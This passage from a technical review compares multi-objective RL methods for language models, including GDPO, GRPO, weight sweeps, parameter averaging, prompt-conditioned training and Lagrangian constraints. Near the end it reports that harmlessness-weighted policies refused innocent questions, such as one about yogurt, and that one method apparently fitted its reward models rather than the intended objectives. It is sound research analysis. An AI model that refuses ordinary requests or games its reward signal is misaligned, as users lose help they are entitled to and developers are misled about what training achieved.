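An obvious remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweights rewards according to their variances so that each contributes evenly. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, has three steps:

1. Normalise each reward within the group, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the designer's weight and add them up.
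3. Normalise these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that the push does not grow with the number of rewards.

In the group with totals (0, 1), only one reward differs between the responses, so the sums after the second step are (−0.71, 0.71). In the group with totals (0, 2), both rewards differ and each contributes 0.71, so the sums are (−1.41, 1.41). The third step rescales both groups in the same way, so the second group still gets twice the push. In the group that resembles A, B and C, the sums are 0.05, −0.11 and 0.06. The balanced response still has the lowest sum, but the push against it is now weak compared with that on prompts where the objectives agree.

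Another example from Liu and colleagues does not work as they describe. Three responses each earn exactly one of two rewards, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on the first and (0, 0, 1) on the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and GDPO is supposed to tell them apart. After normalisation, however, the first reward gives (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second gives (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). With equal weights these cancel, so GDPO also gives all three an advantage of zero.

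It is also unclear whether GRPO loses anything that matters. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that under GRPO, if the other responses in the group stay fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward. GRPO therefore doesn't distinguish between two responses with the same total but different strengths. The researchers treat this as a flaw, but a designer who chooses a weighted sum has decided that such responses are equally good.

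GDPO can distinguish them because it uses different weights for different groups. Dividing a score by its standard deviation has the same effect as dividing its weight by the same amount. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a problem are correct and 15 of 16 are short enough. After normalisation, the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer is 1.9, while the gap between a short answer and an over-long one is 4.0. With equal weights, GDPO therefore penalises exceeding the limit about twice as heavily as being wrong, whereas GRPO penalises the two faults equally. GDPO's penalty for a fault increases as the fault becomes rarer.

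This can help with a rule that the designer wants the policy to follow almost without exception, but it can also magnify trivial differences. If the harmlessness scores in a group range only from 0.90 to 0.92, GDPO stretches them to the same spread as scores that range from 0.1 to 0.9, even though much of the variation may be noise from the reward model.

### Tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first compared the two algorithms on tool calling, in which a model must request outside functions with the right names and values. They trained small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question. One reward was 1 for output in the required format and 0 otherwise. The other ran from −3 to 3 and measured how closely the calls matched the correct ones. The results below are averages over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

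| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The third row shows the results of a simpler remedy, omitting the division. Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then give different advantages, (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), yet the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The scales probably contributed, since correctness could change the total by 6 points and format by only 1. Ordinary GRPO partly compensates for this difference, because when a group's responses differ only in format, the division scales their advantages up to the usual size. GDPO gives the two rewards equal spread everywhere, so its lead here may come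 as much from better-balanced scales as from finer distinctions between responses.

The mathematics experiment avoids this problem because both of its rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct final answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem, and tested them on five benchmarks. Before training, an average of 54.2 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers exceeded the limit. GRPO reduced this to 0.9 per cent and GDPO to 0.2 per cent, while average accuracy rose from 68.0 per cent to 68.3 per cent with GRPO and 68.8 per cent with GDPO.

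The averages do not show that accuracy fell on the hardest benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition. DeepSeek-R1-7B fell from 55.4 per cent before training to 53.1 with GDPO and 50.2 with GRPO. The other two models were also most accurate before training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, fell from 63.7 per cent to 56.9 with GDPO and 54.6 with GRPO. Before training, the three models exceeded the 4,000-token limit on 71 to 92 per cent of their AIME answers, so the limit took away reasoning they had been using.

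GDPO's lead over GRPO is also less uniform than the paper suggests. GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1-7B and on two with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. AIME has only 30 questions, so GDPO's 2.9-point lead on it with DeepSeek-R1-7B amounts to less than one question.

### Why the easier objective comes first

With both algorithms, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, correctness declined again with GRPO, and the model's longest answers became much longer.

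Liu and colleagues attribute the order to difficulty. A model can meet a length limit on every problem by writing less, but getting more answers right requires different reasoning for different problems. The length reward also provides a signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because some are still shorter than others. With equal weights, a short wrong answer earns the same total as a long correct one, so a model loses no reward by cutting short reasoning that would have led to a correct but overlong answer.

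### Weights against gates

Lowering the weight on the easier reward seems the natural correction. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They then repeated the experiment with a gate that paid for brevity only when the answer was correct. These are the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO:

| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate (%) | Over-length, no gate (%) | Accuracy, gate (%) | Over-length, gate (%) |
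|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 54.4 | 1.5 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.50 | 53.8 | 0.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Halving the length weight without a gate hardly changed the model's behaviour. Adding the gate while keeping the full length weight raised accuracy by 4.6 points, past the untrained model's 55.4 per cent, and raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With the gate, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short, which removes the incentive to give up early on problems the model might solve. It also removes the direct incentive to be brief on problems the model can't solve, which may account for many of the over-long answers.

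The researchers conclude that weights do not reliably express priorities when objectives differ greatly in difficulty. But their results do not show that training ignored the weight of 0.5. Moving from the first policy in the table to the gated one at the same weight gains 4.6 points of accuracy but loses 12.1 points of compliance with the limit. A plain weighted sum favours the gated policy only if the length weight is below 4.6 ÷ 12.1, or about 0.38. This threshold is approximate because GDPO's normalisation changes the effective weights. A designer who really values staying within the limit half as much as being right should prefer the policy that almost always stays within it. On this reading, the designer's mistake was to value brevity on its own, when only answers that were both short and correct were useful.

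The weights were still hard to use with the gate. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 more than doubled the over-length rate on AIME, and further cuts barely changed it. Under GRPO, the gated weights had a smoother effect. As the length weight fell from 1 to 0.25, over-length answers rose from 29.2 to 51.2 per cent and accuracy from 53.3 to 56.8 per cent.

### Independent tests of GDPO

Other groups have compared GDPO with GRPO on their own tasks. Hu and colleagues trained four coding models on seven rewards, including rewards for valid syntax, passing all the tests and running speed. They averaged the share of correct programs over four benchmarks. In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to give each remembered fact about a user the right amount of influence on an answer. An answer scores 100 if every fact has the right influence, and each level of error halves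 the score.

| Source | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.96 | 25.95 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 67.61 | 72.25 |
| Cao and colleagues | Ministral-3-8B | 77.21 | 76.98 |
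| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | 78.25 | 79.39 |

GDPO is well ahead on Qwen3-8B and somewhat ahead on the largest coding model. The other five differences are small, and two of the three for memory use are about the size of the variation between random seeds. Both groups were promoting their own methods, which beat GRPO and GDPO on these measures. Hu and colleagues' method keeps the weighted total and changes only the divisor, replacing covariances with correlations so that a reward on a large scale can't dominate it. Cao and colleagues also found that neither GRPO nor GDPO reliably improved both sides of the trade-off, since on at least one model each reduced overuse of memory but increased underuse, or the reverse.

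Separate normalisation did help in *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model both to be accurate and to produce more tokens in parallel. Training without separate normalisation was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak. The method still needed other safeguards, including an extra loss that raised the probability of correct answers. Training eventually collapsed when the researchers stopped filtering out prompts whose responses were all wrong or all nearly equal in speed.

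The clearest negative report is *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), in which a practitioner trained a search agent on five rewards, including accuracy, use of evidence and cost. Four versions that normalised each reward separately all did worse than one that used a single gated total. Verma blames correlation between the rewards, since an agent that searches thoroughly tends to be more accurate but also to cost more, and separate normalisation can make the rewards' effects cancel. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because he tested his own variant rather than NVIDIA's, the runs were small, and one ran out of memory, but it does support trying a gate first.

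### Weights that change during training

If a model learns brevity in the first 100 steps, a fixed weight on brevity keeps directing training effort at something the model already does. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to redirect that effort in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*.

The first keeps the designer's weights but multiplies all rewards by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the model has extended the frontier found so far. This improved every objective in some settings but worsened some objectives in others. The reported gains with GRPO are hard to explain, because every response in a group shares the multiplier, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Any effect must have come through another part of training, such as a KL penalty.

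The second method changes the weights themselves. It uses each objective's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. At each step, the weight on objective i becomes

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × exp(ηIᵢ ÷ μ), where Iᵢ = gradientᵢ · (sum of all the gradients)

and the method rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here η is a learning rate, and μ limits how fast the weights move. The dot product Iᵢ is large when objective i still has a steep gradient and when improving it also helps the others. An objective that the model has already mastered has a gradient near zero and gradually loses weight to the rest.

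In tests on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight moved to accuracy. With GRPO, the models on the resulting frontier averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.980. The best fixed weights in the same comparison matched the accuracy but used 831 tokens. Across three algorithms, the method reached its frontier an average of about six steps sooner, out of roughly 70.

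The advantage over fixed weights is less certain than this suggests. In the paper's other experiment, which used the same model and problems but a different learning-rate schedule, GRPO with fixed weights averaged 83.7 per cent, 650 tokens and 0.970. The schedule seems to have mattered about as much as whether the weights were fixed or changing.

The rule also doesn't protect an objective when a conflicting objective has a larger gradient. Suppose the gradients of two objectives lie along the same line, with values of 2 and −1. Their sum is 1, so I is 2 for the first and −1 for the second. With equal starting weights and η ÷ μ = 0.1, the weights move to 0.57 and 0.43, which favours the objective with the larger gradient. Lu and colleagues intend this version for cases where nobody has stated a preferred trade-off. They also report limited gains on two models for which shorter answers always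 meant lower accuracy.

### When gradients conflict

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that conflicting objectives still interfere with each other in GDPO, because it combines the rewards into one advantage before updating the policy. Another family of methods keeps a separate gradient for each objective until the update, then looks for a step that improves every objective. Chen and colleagues adapt one of these methods to language models. They compute a loss for each objective directly from preference pairs, without reward models. Each loss falls as the policy, compared with a reference model, makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

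Let gᵢ be the gradient of loss i and wᵢ its weight. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary weighted gradient, g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ.
2. Find the mixture G = Σ pᵢgᵢ, with non-negative pᵢ adding up to 1, that minimises G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖. This gives most influence to the losses that g₀ neglects. The constant c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
3. Reduce any pᵢ that exceeds wᵢ to wᵢ and recompute G. Chen and colleagues added this step, which they call clipping.
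4. Move the parameters against g₀ + c‖g₀‖ × G ÷ ‖G‖.

For example, take a model with two parameters, gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and c = 0.8. The table shows how fast each loss falls at the start of a step.

| Method | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Correction without clipping | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correction with clipping | 0.66 | 0.05 |

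The weighted sum improves the first objective and worsens the second. The unclipped correction improves both at the same rate, even though the designer prefers the first. With clipping, the first objective improves fastest and the second still improves a little.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 92,858 pairs of summaries, using quality and brevity as objectives. The better summary was the longer one in 60 per cent of the pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, the weighted sum raised quality but reduced brevity, while the new method improved both. The new method also reached the outermost frontier on both models they tried.

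The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were more mixed. GPT-5.1 judged the method's answers against those of two rival methods, giving priority to harmlessness. Across 24 comparisons, the new method's win rate ranged from 43 to 79 per cent, and it was below half in 6. Some of these losses reflect the priority given to harmlessness, because the new method tended to give up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

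A designer who corrects the gradients must still choose weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, their method settles only at points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero, so training on the weighted sum could have stopped there too. The weights therefore determine where the method can settle. The correction changes the path training takes, which matters because a loss can have many such points and real training usually stops before it settles at one.

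## Finding out which trade-offs are achievable

To choose weights well, a designer needs to know which policy each set of weights leads to, but each training run shows this for only one set. The designer therefore has to estimate the Pareto frontier from a limited number of points.

### Sweeping over weights

The direct approach is to train a separate policy for each of several weightings and plot their reward vectors. For two objectives, researchers often use eleven weightings, raising the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions. The eleven runs took 102 hours on an A100 GPU, or about nine hours each. With the same steps, three objectives have 66 possible weightings and four have 286, so at the same rate the sweeps would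 take roughly 600 and 2,700 hours.

The points may also be poorly spread along the frontier. Weighted sums miss the parts of a frontier that bend inwards, and evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced policies. With only A, B and C to choose from, ten of the eleven weightings would lead to A or C, the two extremes. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a simple simulation where a fisherman can either fish or gather wood. Nine policies were trained with different weights, and they often collected mostly one good. Time spent fishing can't be spent gathering wood, so the frontier is probably close to a straight line, like the edge between A and C.

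If the points cluster together, either the sweep has missed part of the frontier or there is little trade-off to find. Lee and colleagues describe a check that needs no extra training. They scored responses from a model not yet trained on either reward, then counted how often the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would match half the time. Harmlessness and helpfulness scores matched on only 26 per cent of pairs, so improving one usually reduces the other. For one pair of summary scores, the figure was 44 per cent, and even policies trained separately for each weighting ended up close together.

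### Scoring a frontier with hypervolume

Researchers usually compare estimated frontiers by their *hypervolume*. This is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the policies found, counting every reward vector that at least one of those policies matches or beats. With two objectives, the region is an area. Take A, with helpfulness 0.90 and harmlessness 0.30, and C, with 0.30 and 0.90, and put the reference point at (0, 0). Each policy covers a rectangle of area 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, and the rectangles overlap in a square of area 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The hypervolume is

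0.27 + 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.45

B, at (0.55, 0.60), adds only the part of its rectangle that the other two don't cover, which is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The total rises to 0.525.

The choice of reference point can change which frontier looks better. Measured from (0, 0), B alone has a hypervolume of 0.33, less than the 0.45 for A and C together. Measured from (0.20, 0.20), B has 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14, more than the 0.07 + 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.13 for A and C together. Lee and colleagues put the reference point slightly below the worst score any method in their comparison received on each objective. Including one very bad method could therefore change all the hypervolumes and possibly their order.

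The hypervolume also depends on how many points the designer counts. Adding all random mixtures of A and C raises it from 0.45 to 0.63 without further training. A method evaluated at more weightings therefore has an advantage.

### Averaging parameters

An early shortcut needs one training run per objective instead of one per weighting. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, used this recipe:

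1. Make several copies of the same fine-tuned model and train each on a different reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters. With two copies, each parameter becomes λ × its value in one copy + (1 − λ) × its value in the other.
3. Try several values of λ on validation prompts and keep the one with the best trade-off.

Trying another λ requires generating and scoring responses but no training. The result is a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one of the copies.

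A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging parameters could easily have produced a useless model. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every objective as the weighted average of the copies' scores. An equal average of A and C, for example, would need to score at least 0.60 on both objectives, which is the expected score from choosing A or C at random. The second is that the averaged models trace the whole Pareto frontier. Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case that is plausible when the copies' parameters stay close together. Starting from the same pretrained model tends to keep them close, but the first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

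They tested the method by training LLaMA 7B to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Their version of hypervolume measures the area between the frontier and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging took two training runs and came close to matching a full sweep over reward weights. It scored 0.367 on news articles, compared with 0.340 for the sweep, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 1.186.

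### Combining policies during generation

A developer can also keep the trained policies separate and combine their output probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, developed this method and proved that parameter averaging has no comparable guarantee. With a KL penalty, it may be impossible to obtain the best policy for a given weighting by averaging the trained models' parameters.

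The method relies on the product rule for weighted sums that Xiong and Singh describe, which takes only a few lines to derive. For a prompt x, the policy that maximises reward rᵢ minus a KL penalty of strength β is

πᵢ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(rᵢ(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Zᵢ(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

exp(rᵢ ÷ β) = Zᵢ × πᵢ ÷ π_ref

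The best policy for the weighted reward Σ αᵢrᵢ has the same form, with π proportional to π_ref × exp(Σ αᵢrᵢ ÷ β). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so substituting the previous line gives

π ∝ π_ref × Π (Zᵢ × πᵢ ÷ π_ref)^αᵢ

Each Zᵢ depends on the prompt but not the response, so it changes all the probabilities by the same factor and drops out. The weights add up to 1, so the product divides by π_ref exactly once and cancels the π_ref in front. What remains is

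π ∝ Π πᵢ^αᵢ

Computing the exact probabilities would require adding up this product over every possible response. Shi and colleagues therefore build the response one token at a time, always choosing the token that makes the product largest so far. This is an approximation because the best next token may not begin the best response. Suppose two policies both begin an answer with "Yes" with probability 0.55 and "No" with probability 0.45. After "Yes", one policy gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After "No", both policies always continue in the same way. With equal weights, either response beginning with "Yes" has a product of 0.55 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.165, while the response beginning with "No" has 0.45. The token-by-token rule still starts with "Yes", because 0.55 is greater than 0.45.

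In practice the approximation worked well. Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, combining the models' probabilities gave 12.8 per cent more reward than averaging their parameters. It did worse than retraining at balancing harmlessness and humour, but on Reddit summaries its frontier generally lay outside the one from a full sweep. The sweep's policies were probably not optimal for their weightings, since optimal policies would have been hard to beat.

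Combining policies token by token requires less training but more computation at inference, because every policy has to process every token. The policies must share a tokenizer but can differ in size, whereas parameter averaging requires identical architectures. Shi and colleagues could not directly measure the KL divergence from the reference model under the token-by-token rule, so they could not rule out that some of the extra reward came from moving further from that model. They offered sample responses as evidence that the outputs had not strayed far.

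### Training one model for every weighting

Another approach is to train a single model that takes the desired weights as input. A user or developer might write "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before a question. During training, the algorithm draws random weights, adds them to the prompt and uses the same weights to combine the rewards. The model learns to adjust its behaviour to the stated weights, and the developer can trace a frontier by changing the weights in the prompt.

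Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, developed a method of this kind called MO-ODPO. At each step, the model generates two responses to a prompt that includes the weights. Reward models, which aren't given the weights, score both responses on each objective, and the response with the higher weighted total is preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then increases the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, measured against a reference model.

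Gupta and colleagues trained two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries. They compared MO-ODPO with parameter averaging, prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning and Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target scores into the prompt instead of weights. At the eleven weightings tested, MO-ODPO's frontier lay outside those of all the other methods except one, which averaged the parameters of models each trained with DPO on a single objective. That method scored higher on each objective separately but produced worse compromises between them. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged 1,000 responses, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of the other methods.

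The results depended on the weights used in training. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, sampling mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, sampling mostly balanced weights produced a model that gave much the same trade-off whichever one the prompt specified.

Multi-Objective Control (He and colleagues, April 2026) adds a penalty to the weighted reward when the model's average scores differ too much from the requested weights. Weights of (0.5, 0.5), for example, call for scores of 0.5 and 0.5. Because this treats the weights partly as a target, it can penalize a policy for doing better than requested. A policy scoring 0.60 on both objectives would have a mean squared error of 0.01 and would incur a penalty if the tolerance were smaller than that.

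He and colleagues trained Llama models on prompts from Anthropic's data, using a single A6000 GPU. These are the hypervolumes they report:

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Sweep over weights | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Parameter averaging | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The sweep was at a disadvantage because it had only five weightings while the other methods had eleven, but this cannot explain the lead over the other two rivals. The size of the lead on humour is still surprising, because a policy trained for one weighting should do at least as well there as a model that has to handle all of them. The sweep's policies may have fallen well short of what was achievable.

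Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, published in October 2026, chooses the training weights as it goes. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw eight prompts with random weightings and score the model's responses.
2. Shift the distribution of weightings towards those with the lowest combined scores.
3. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution and train the model on the weighted reward.

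No fixed distribution of weights did well on both pairs of objectives tested. Of the three distributions, the one concentrated on balanced weights was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

However, a low combined score doesn't always mean the model needs more training. With A, B and C, the best possible weighted sum is 0.90 when all the weight is on one objective but only 0.60 when the weights are equal. Step 2 would therefore tend to favour balanced weights even if the model were already doing as well as possible everywhere.

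Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five other methods on BeaverTails, using Llama 2 7B throughout. Three were the sweep, parameter averaging and Rewards-in-Context. The other two were Bone Soups, which averages models trained on unequal mixtures of rewards, and Panacea, which feeds the reward weights into small added layers. The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
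|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over weights | 101.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Parameter averaging | 18.5 | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 4.55 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 8.87 |

In the plotted frontiers, MAESTRO matched or exceeded the sweep with less than a tenth of the compute. On Reddit summaries, its hypervolume was 1.478 and Bone Soups' was 1.470, a difference much smaller than the variation between random seeds. The hypervolumes in this table are not comparable with those of He and colleagues because the reference points differ.

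Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with Llama 2 7B. The frontier collapsed, meaning that the model behaved nearly the same at every weighting, and further training barely widened it. They attribute this to their own set-up, since Gupta and colleagues used a different model, trained all of its parameters and trained for longer.

### Why a measured frontier is a lower bound

Every measured point is achievable, apart from sampling error, because a policy produced it. But points that no training run reached may also be achievable, so a measured frontier is only a lower bound on the true one. Rame and colleagues note that the true frontier is unknown in real applications and has meaning only relative to a training procedure. A better starting model, algorithm, dataset or choice of settings could move the frontier outwards.

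The amount of training alone can greatly change which trade-offs appear achievable. MO-ODPO offered only a narrow range of trade-offs after one pass through the summary data, but further passes widened it considerably. A designer who stopped after the first pass might have concluded that the objectives themselves allowed little choice.

Changes to the training data give a stronger test, because the model and algorithm can stay the same. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, define a pair of responses as consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective. They began with a model trained to be harmless, which gave harmless answers to 90.4 per cent of dangerous requests and had a helpfulness win rate of 35.9 per cent. They then trained it for helpfulness on three versions of the same dataset:

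| Pairs used | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent only | 91.0 | 43.4 |

Training on consistent pairs improved both objectives, but it improved helpfulness much less than training on all the pairs did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the consistent subset was too small. To address this, they sampled eight new responses to each prompt, scored them along with the original two, and chose the consistent pair with the largest difference in reward.

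The published version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), tests simultaneous training on both objectives. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* tests its own method, MORA, with the same starting model and benchmarks. MORA finds prompts that draw unhelpful answers and uses a language model to merge each one with a request of a different kind. It keeps the merged prompts to which the model gives both acceptable and unacceptable answers, then trains on the pair of answers with the largest difference in reward. This produced 5,856 new examples, which replaced the original safety data. All training below used DPO.

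| Training data | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Original pairs | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| New responses, chosen by average score | 94.0 | 70.1 |
| New responses, consistent pairs only | 96.3 | 77.0 |
| MORA's merged prompts | 96.5 | 79.1 |

A designer who had seen only the result for the original pairs would have badly underestimated what this model could do, because better data raised the share of harmless answers by 40 points and the helpfulness win rate by 6 to 8 points.

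The cause of the gain is less clear. Most of the improvement in harmlessness appeared without the consistency requirement, when the researchers scored new responses on both objectives and chose pairs by average score. In a separate experiment that trained for harmlessness and then helpfulness, adding the requirement raised harmless answers from 70.0 to 84.2 per cent but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 69.6 to 62.9. That looks more like a different trade-off than an outward shift of the frontier.

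The MORA paper argues that the prompts themselves limit what training can achieve. In its experiments, choosing pairs from 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 left the helpfulness win rate at about 54 per cent. But Xu and colleagues reached 77 per cent without rewriting any prompts, on a different helpfulness dataset. The prompts were probably not the only limit, and how the pairs were chosen may have mattered as much. MORA also beats consistent pairs by only 2 points of helpfulness and 0.2 points of harmlessness. The paper gives the average of MORA's two scores as 86.67, but they average 87.8.

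The tests make a joint gain easier to achieve than the word "conflict" suggests, because they measure harmlessness on openly dangerous requests and helpfulness on general questions. A policy can do well on both by refusing the dangerous requests and answering the rest. Lee and colleagues scored both objectives on the same harmful questions, where a refusal that raises the harmlessness score usually lowers the helpfulness score. Better data may do much less to improve that trade-off.

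### What the scores leave out

All these frontiers show only the measured objectives. A, C and the coin toss between them have a combined hypervolume of 0.54, while A, C and B have 0.525. A designer who compares hypervolumes will therefore prefer the coin toss, although B is twice as candid, which the hypervolume doesn't count. A search that is better at finding the measured frontier will pass over B more reliably.

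The scores can also measure their objectives inaccurately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their humour score rewards short, casual replies over long explanations, while their helpfulness score rewards detail. Part of the apparent conflict between humour and helpfulness may therefore be a conflict between short and long answers.

Lee and colleagues found a more serious fault when they rescored responses with reward models not used in training. On Anthropic's data, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about yogurt's health benefits. The reward model used in training had scored these refusals highly, but the new one penalised them. Under the new scores, the half of each frontier that favoured harmlessness got worse on both objectives, so part of the apparent trade-off was actually a loss. MAESTRO's frontier was still the outermost, but that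 of Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. They suspect that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the reward models used in training instead of the objectives those models were meant to measure.

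## Setting minimum standards and budgets

A designer who uses weights has to decide how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Deciding what would be unacceptable is often easier. An operator may be unable to set that weight but know that it will not release an assistant whose average harmlessness is below 0.50 or pay for more than 650 tokens per answer. The designer can use these limits as constraints and maximise helpfulness among the policies that meet them.

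### The multiplier as an adjustable weight

With a single threshold b, the problem is

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harmlessness ≥ b

The usual method replaces this with one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = average helpfulness + λ × (average harmlessness − b)

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and it can't be negative. Training alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to raise L while λ stays fixed, and then it updates the multiplier:

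new λ = max(0, λ + η × (b − average harmlessness))

where η is a step size. If the policy falls short of the threshold, λ rises and harmlessness counts for more in the next policy update. If the policy exceeds the threshold, λ falls. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same procedure for costs that have to stay below a limit. The multiplier is therefore a weight on harmlessness that training adjusts until the policy meets the threshold.

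For assistants A, B and C with a harmlessness floor of 0.50, the best mixture runs A two thirds of the time and C one third, which gives a harmlessness of exactly 0.50 and a helpfulness of 0.70. The corresponding multiplier is 1. Below 1, L is highest for A, and above 1 it is highest for C. At 1, A, C and all their mixtures have an L of 0.70, while B has 0.65. The multiplier is also the rate at which helpfulness falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers helpfulness by 0.01.

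In a plain weighted sum, this tie meant that training did not favor a balanced mixture. With multiplier updates, training alternates between A and C instead. Suppose λ starts at 0.05, η is 0.5, and each policy step finds the best policy for the current λ. A is best at first, and its shortfall of 0.20 raises λ by 0.10 per step. When λ reaches 1.05, C becomes the best policy, and its surplus of 0.40 lowers λ to 0.85. Training then repeats the cycle A, A, C. Averaged over the cycle, the policy is the right mixture, but a developer who keeps only the latest version gets either A or C.

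Real training changes the policy more gradually, but the policy can still swing back and forth. Agnihotri remarks that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce their constraints weakly. *CSPO* (2026) finds that the risk is greatest where a small change in the policy's parameters has a large effect on the constraint, and it scales its corrections by the constraint's gradient to reduce overshooting.

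Each additional threshold gets its own multiplier. If we also set a budget of 650 tokens per answer, A can run only 62.5 per cent of the time. Helpfulness falls to 0.675 and harmlessness rises to 0.525. The harmlessness floor no longer restricts anything, so its multiplier falls to zero. The multiplier on tokens settles at 0.0015 points of helpfulness per token.

The method depends on mixing policies. If the developer had to release A, B or C on its own, B would be the most helpful policy that meets the harmlessness floor. But L is a weighted sum for any fixed λ, and B does not have the highest sum at any weight, so adjusting λ would never select B.

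### When no policy meets the threshold

If the designer raises the harmlessness floor to 0.95, no policy or mixture qualifies, because the most harmless policy, C, reaches only 0.90. The multiplier rises until training settles on C, which is also the least helpful of the three policies. It then keeps rising, because C still falls short by 0.05 at every update.

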